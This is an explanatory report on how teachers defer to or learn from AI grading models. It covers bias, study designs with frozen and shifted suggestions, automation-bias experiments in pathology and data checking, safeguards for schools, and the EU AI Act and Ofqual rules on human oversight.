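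The size of the bias is hard to judge because the public data contain only the bands, not the raters' exact scores. Raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. A typical German speaker's medium essay may therefore be closer to the top of that band than a typical Japanese speaker's, and some of the difference in the model's grades may be deserved. The finding is still a reason to check a grading model for this bias.

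Removing names from scripts wouldn't solve such a problem, because traces of a first language are in the writing itself. It does help with bias that comes from information about the student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an older experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for identical writing when the prompt mentioned the student's race or social background.

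What deference does to a group depends on the teacher's bias as well as the model's:

final bias = (1 − weight on advice) × teacher's bias + weight on advice × model's bias

If a fair teacher moves halfway towards a model that marks a group 0.4 points too low, the group loses 0.2 points. If the model is fair and the teacher marks the group 0.4 points too low, the same move halves the group's loss to 0.2 points. A school can't tell which of these has happened from agreement between teachers. It has to compare independent grades for each group, with enough students in each to detect a small difference. OpRaise advises British universities to make sure that any use of AI marking meets their duties under the Equality Act, because both language use and level of attainment affected the models' marks.

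### The case for a shared reference

Unaided teachers don't meet the standard applied so far to AI-assisted grading. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports noticeable disagreement between human graders even in calculus, especially on borderline answers and unusual methods. Students can legitimately complain if their marks depend on which teaching assistant graded the script, and giving all the graders a shared reference resolves that complaint.

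In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who work for No More Marking, a company that uses AI judges in its writing assessments, report that two people comparing two pieces of creative writing agree on which is better about 85% of the time, and that AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements, most turned out to be human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. They also report that AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, but this is weaker evidence because judges built on the same model share its faults.

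The variance example supports their case up to a point. Without a model, two teachers' grades for the same essay typically differ by 1.4 points (the standard deviation of the difference). If both teachers move halfway towards the model's grade, this falls to 0.7, so it matters half as much which teacher a student happens to get. If the model is as good as the teachers, each grade also becomes more accurate. With the poorest model in the earlier table, the difference still falls to 0.7, but each grade becomes less accurate than it would be without a model.

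A shared reference can also make a student's degree result less accurate while making each grade more accurate. Suppose ten teachers on ten courses mark a student independently, each with an error variance of 1. Their errors largely cancel, so the error variance of the student's average is 0.10. Now suppose every teacher moves their grade halfway towards the same model's grade, and half of the model's error variance comes from a lasting bias for or against the student's style, such as higher marks for long sentences. The error variance of each grade falls from 1 to 0.5. But the style bias is the same in all ten courses and doesn't cancel, so the error variance of the average rises to 0.16.

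These figures are an illustration, and teachers can share prejudices about style too. A university could measure how much of a model's error recurs for the same student from course to course, and the models' sensitivity to vocabulary and sentence structure in the OpRaise essays suggests that some of it does. Using a different model in each course would help only a little if the models' grading errors were as closely related as their forecasting errors are.

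Teachers can benefit from a shared reference without moving their marks towards it. ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that funded OpRaise, suggests using a model as a "second pair of eyes", where a large gap between its mark and the human one prompts another human reading. If the teacher grades before seeing the model's mark, that mark can reveal a slip or a misread script without influencing the teacher's first mark.

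## How to separate learning from deference in studies and in schools

To find out whether the teacher's grading or the model's changed, researchers need grades that each gave without seeing the other's, both before the first round and after the last. They also have to keep one side's grading fixed while they measure changes in the other's. No study described so far did all of this, but the steps are simple, and schools can use several of them in ordinary marking.

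### A study that tracks both sides

Suppose researchers recruit history teachers who mark essays out of 10. Each teacher first marks 30 essays alone, and the model marks the same essays separately. The teachers and the model then grade together for five rounds, each with new essays, before marking another 30 essays separately. Half the teachers start with one set of 30 and finish with another, and the rest do the reverse, so that a weaker set of essays isn't mistaken for stricter marking. A panel of examiners who never see the model's grades also marks both sets, which provides the study's only evidence of whether a change in the grades was an improvement.

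The researchers assign the teachers at random to four groups:

- full loop: teachers see the model's suggestions, and their corrections go into its instructions after each round
- frozen model: teachers see the suggestions, but the model never changes
- hidden grades: teachers mark alone, and the model learns from their marks
- shifted suggestions: software adds a point to the frozen model's grade, subtracts a point or leaves it alone, at random, before the teacher sees it.

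A frozen model's grading can't change, so if the gap narrows in that group, the teachers' grading has changed. Practice alone could be the reason, since people who mark hundreds of essays may become stricter or more lenient. The teachers who don't see the model's grades get the same practice, so subtracting their change from the frozen group's leaves the lasting effect of seeing those grades.

The hidden-grades group isolates learning, because its teachers have nothing to defer to. The full loop shows what happens when teachers and the model can each adjust to the other. Teachers might defer more to a model that is visibly adopting their standard, and the model might learn from marks that its own suggestions have influenced.

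Researchers can measure deference by randomly adding a point to the model's suggested grade or subtracting one before teachers see it. The change carries no information about the essay, so any effect on the teachers' grades is deference. If essays with an added point finish 0.6 points higher on average than essays with a subtracted point, the teachers give the suggestion a weight of 0.6/2 = 0.3, since the two shifts are 2 points apart. The software has to hide the model's written reasons, which would no longer match the grade. The shifts also have to be small, because a teacher who sees several absurd suggestions will stop trusting the others. The researchers should use old essays, so that no student's result depends on an altered grade.

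The table shows the expected results if the teachers start at an average of 7 and the model at 5. Over the whole study, learning is assumed to close half of that gap and lasting deference to close a quarter. The gaps are between independent grades.

| Result | Learning only | Deference only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gap, full loop | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Final gap, frozen model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
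| Final gap, hidden grades | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect of a one-point shift on the teacher's final grade | None | Above zero | Above zero | None |

The full loop alone can't show which explanation is right, because a final gap of 1.5 could also come from a model that learns slowly. Shifted suggestions could also change the teachers' final grades while the frozen group's gap stays at 2.0. In that case, the teachers would be deferring on each essay but keeping their own standard, and their old grades would return if the school switched the model off.

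Such a study would be large but feasible. If teachers' own drift has a standard deviation of half a point, researchers need about 63 teachers in each group, or about 250 across four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between two groups. The Greek experiment on suggested marks recruited 1,339 teachers, though each reviewed only one exercise. Because teachers in the same department talk to each other, it would be safer to assign whole departments to a group, which would require more teachers.

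### The same time without the feedback

In the hidden-grades group, whoever revises the model's instructions gets the teachers' corrections and several more attempts, and the extra attempts might help on their own. Alexander (2026) measured the effect of extra attempts in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models each wrote data science projects, each with code and a short paper. A grader model scored each project on a 26-item rubric, and the writer revised it twice using the scores and comments. In a control condition, the writers had the same time and number of tool calls for two revisions, but received no scores, comments or report on whether their code had run.

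| | First draft | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven writers | 59% | 65% | 73% |
| Without Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 74% | 78% |

Alexander's main comparison, 78% against 74%, leaves out Haiku 4.5 because feedback helped it far more than the others. The grader in each run scored the first drafts, and the six models other than the writer scored the later ones, so the columns are only roughly comparable. On these figures, the chance to revise accounts for about three fifths of the improvement among the six writers without Haiku 4.5, and about two fifths among all seven. Without a control, all of the improvement would have appeared to come from the feedback.

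The experiment also shows how easily noise can be mistaken for progress. When the same grader scored the same final project three times, the scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, and about half of the score changes in the last round were no larger than the grader's inconsistency. Although no teachers took part and the loop improved projects rather than grading, the lesson also applies to the design of grading studies. A grading study needs a fifth group, in which someone revises the model's instructions equally often without seeing corrections, and some essays that the model grades twice with the same instructions.

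### A second look without the suggestion

Human graders need a similar control, as an experiment on pathologists illustrates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each session came with a ten-second countdown.

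The experts' average weight on the AI's prediction was 0.51. It was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring that grows under time pressure. They did not use the usual formula for weight on advice, however, but a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − suggested| + |final − first|)

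Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60%, and the expert then says 30%. The usual weight is −0.5, because the expert moved away from the AI. The formula above gives 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25. Any inconsistency between the two sessions therefore counts as reliance, even if the expert ignored the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which direction matters, and it gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55. This isn't clean evidence of influence either. An accurate AI and an expert who looks again are both estimating the same true percentage, so the expert's second estimate will partly resemble the AI's prediction even if the expert never sees it. If experts were as accurate as the AI and made entirely fresh errors each time, this alone could give the AI's prediction a weight of about 0.5. Experts probably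 repeat some of their errors, which would make the effect smaller, but nobody in the experiment repeated the task without the AI, so the effect can't be measured and subtracted.

The countdown result has a similar weakness. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points with the countdown and 13.6 without it, so they had more reason to rely on the AI when hurried. With the AI's help, those average errors fell to 12.2 and 11.7 points. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold followed an incorrect AI prediction to the wrong side. In 29 others, a correct AI prediction moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

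### Safeguards in ordinary marking

A school can't run five groups, but it can collect some independent grades and test how well its teachers check the model. Suppose a department has 1,000 scripts that take six minutes each, or 100 hours in total. If the model's suggestions save 23% of that time, as they did in the Brussels mathematics trial, assisted marking takes 77 hours. The table shows roughly how much extra time these checks would take.

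| Safeguard | Extra hours |
|---|---|
| Teachers grade every script before seeing the suggestion | 36–40 |
| The school withholds the suggestion on a random 100 scripts | 2.3 |
| Someone re-marks a random 50 scripts blind | 5 |
| The school plants errors in 20 suggestions and checks the final marks | 2 |
| A second grader marks the 100 scripts with the largest disagreements | 10 |

The last four take up about 19 of the 23 hours saved, so schools with little time to spare will have to choose among them. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, also warns that it is hard to add human review without losing the efficiency gains.

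#### Grading first, or withholding the suggestion

Grading first gives the school an independent grade for every script, and the evaluators in Ghana who worked this way moved only about a fifth of the way towards GPT-4. It also takes more of teachers' time than any other safeguard. The range in the table assumes that they take 13 to 17% longer than they would alone, as those evaluators did. Grading first can fail unnoticed if teachers grade less carefully the first time because they expect a suggestion to follow.

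Withholding the model's grade on some scripts takes much less work. The model grades all 1,000 scripts, but the teacher doesn't see its grade on a random 100. Suppose the teachers' marks average 2 marks below the model's on those scripts and 0.8 below on the rest. Because the school chose the scripts at random, it can infer that seeing the model's suggestions closes 60% of the gap. Some of that change may come from evidence teachers noticed by reading the model's comments, so 60% is an upper limit on deference.

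A random sample works for a department but hardly for one teacher. If the differences between the teachers' and the model's marks have a standard deviation of 2 marks, 100 scripts are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.4 marks. For a teacher with ten withheld scripts, the margin is 1.2 marks, which is too wide to be useful. Withholding also measures only teachers' current standard. If a year with a generous model has already made them more lenient, their unaided marks will be higher too, and the comparison won't show the change.

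#### Blind re-marking

To detect a change in its teachers' standards, a school needs scripts they marked before it introduced the model. It can remove the marks and comments, mix a few of the scripts into each term's pile, and see whether the same teacher now marks them differently. Differences on a few scripts are weak evidence, because the teacher may remember some of them and one person's marks for the same essay vary. As with the pathologists, the school should compare any change with the change among teachers who don't use the model.

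Estimating reliability requires a colleague to re-mark a sample of the current scripts. There is good evidence for hiding the first mark from that colleague, since examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's study stayed much closer to the original mark when they could see it. But a colleague who uses the same model may have adopted the same habits, and the two will then agree because of those habits. A teacher from another school would be a better choice.

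#### Planted errors

A school can plant errors by replacing a few of the model's suggestions with grades it knows to be wrong, and then count how many the teachers correct. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 2,784 online workers, who each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The software presented every figure as an AI's, but the researchers had written them and knew which were wrong.

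The workers' success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of the misspelled numbers, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes they had to understand the rules to see.

A school that plants only absurd grades will overestimate how well its teachers catch errors. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as full marks for a fluent essay that never answers the question. A single teacher's score is also imprecise, because a teacher who catches eight out of ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Before releasing the results, the school also has to correct every planted grade that teachers missed.

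Another model may be no better at this kind of checking. Alexander made seven versions of a project that had scored well, each with a different deliberate fault, and had all seven models grade every version. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, substantially changed the scores.

#### Sending large disagreements to a second grader

This safeguard focuses people's time on the responses where the model and the teacher differ most. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a marking project that automatically refers responses to a person when the system's confidence is low. The project reached more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many wrong marks the referrals caught. Williamson also cautions that a model's confidence may not match its accuracy.

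Referral can't catch an error that the teacher and the model share, and it depends on their marks being independent. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, far fewer English scripts went to a principal examiner when the second examiner could see the first mark. If teachers see the model's suggestion before they grade, deference will remove many of the disagreements that should trigger another reading. Referral therefore works best when teachers grade first, and the whole system then takes more than the ten hours shown in the table.

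### Making people correct the model, and training them to doubt it

Some safeguards are meant to make teachers check more carefully. A school might, for instance, require them to explain every override. Beck and colleagues tested a similar rule. Half of their workers only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

The workers with the extra task corrected the AI less often and accepted more of its errors. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, and it is a good reason not to require extra work only for disagreeing with the AI. Accuracy did not fall, however, because the workers also rejected fewer correct figures. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for the workers' characteristics.

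Whether that trade is acceptable depends on the purpose of the review. If a school adds human review to catch the model's mistakes, making each correction more work weakens that review. A fairer rule would ask teachers for a one-sentence reason on a random sample of scripts, whether or not they changed the grade.

Other results from the experiment bear on training. People checked the last seven figures no more carefully when the first three were all wrong than when they were all right, though apparently they weren't told about the errors. Workers with a poor opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But the researchers couldn't assign opinions at random, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate, and scepticism did not stop an AI's harsh marks from influencing the Greek teachers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

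Short training in AI literacy, or knowing what AI systems do well and badly, is cheap and popular. Among the experiments described here, the closest test of such training is Vicente and Matute's warning, which suggests that even brief information can reduce over-reliance. But the warning gave students the AI's exact error rate, which schools rarely know, and the students used it within minutes on a task with a clear rule. The result is therefore weak evidence that a staff training day would reduce over-reliance for a whole term.

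Training can also make people too quick to reject an AI's suggestions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, trained tutors overruled the AI more often than untrained people did but were no more accurate. A trial for teachers should therefore assign some to the training and others to an unrelated session, then give both groups a mix of good suggestions and planted errors. It should count the good suggestions that teachers reject as well as the bad ones they accept, and test the teachers again months later.

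### What the rules require

#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps to decide grades is generally high-risk, so its makers and users have extra duties. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring as a high-risk use. A more detailed set of examples from the Commission includes systems that propose grades for tests, quizzes and exams "which count towards a final evaluation", and learning assistants whose reports teachers use to decide end-of-year grades. A system seems to remain in the high-risk category even when a teacher has the final say, since it only has to influence the grade to qualify.

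According to the same examples, a tool that looks back over teachers' completed grading and flags unusual patterns for a person to investigate can fall outside the high-risk rules. A school could use such a tool to look for teachers whose standards have shifted. This exception probably doesn't cover a model that shows the teacher its own grade for each script, even after the teacher has marked it, because the model is still proposing grades. The boundary isn't final. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that such guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

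The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a result applies only to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, and not to grading.

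None of these duties applies to grading systems yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for education until 2 December 2027. Law firms and schools had been preparing for August 2026. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that developers are waiting for, and it covers quality management, not human oversight.

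#### The United Kingdom

In England, an AI system can't be the only marker of a regulated qualification such as a GCSE. Ofqual (2024), the exams regulator, set out this position in a policy paper that it updated in July 2026. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual as saying that its "regulatory approach remains the same". The exam board Gateway Qualifications applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves, and explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person.

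It is less clear how much a person has to do. Williamson writes that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules, but that the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability "remains a key regulatory question". A teacher is involved whether they read every script or only approve a screen of suggested marks. Williamson also says that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity. The working paper describes quality assurance, where AI checks marks that people have given, as one of the more promising uses.

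Universities have a different regulator. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* reports that in November 2026 the Office for Students told universities in England that their assessments must reliably measure what students know and can do, and that it could impose sanctions. The regulator was concerned about students using AI to produce work, not staff using it to mark. A university whose staff deferred to an inaccurate model would also have unreliable grades, but the article doesn't mention that case.

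### Whether a required human check detects deference

A rule that requires a person to review each suggested grade can't ensure that the person judges the work independently. A teacher could approve every suggestion, and the school could still show that a human had reviewed every script. The Act's clause on automation bias also calls for awareness of the bias, but that may not be enough. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many still copied them.

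The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act puts most of the responsibility on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a school, the context includes how many scripts a teacher has to mark and how soon, which these companies don't control.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways authorities can test for compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice matters because a checklist could confirm that teachers have an override button and have attended a briefing on automation bias, but not that they would notice a wrong grade.

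Records of how often teachers override a model don't show how many of its errors they catch. Suppose a model gives seriously wrong grades to 50 of 1,000 scripts, and two teachers each override 40 of its grades, a rate of 4%. One checks carefully and corrects a wrong grade each time, so ten of the errors remain. The other changes grades more or less at random to look diligent. Only about two of those grades will have been wrong, so about 48 of the errors remain.

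Re-marking a random 50 of the grades that each teacher accepted would probably not distinguish the careful teacher from the careless one either. It would find about one error in every two such checks of the careful teacher's grades, and two or three in each check of the careless teacher's. Planting 20 errors among the model's grades for each teacher to review would distinguish them easily. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as the model's real mistakes, the careful teacher would catch about 16 and the careless teacher about one.
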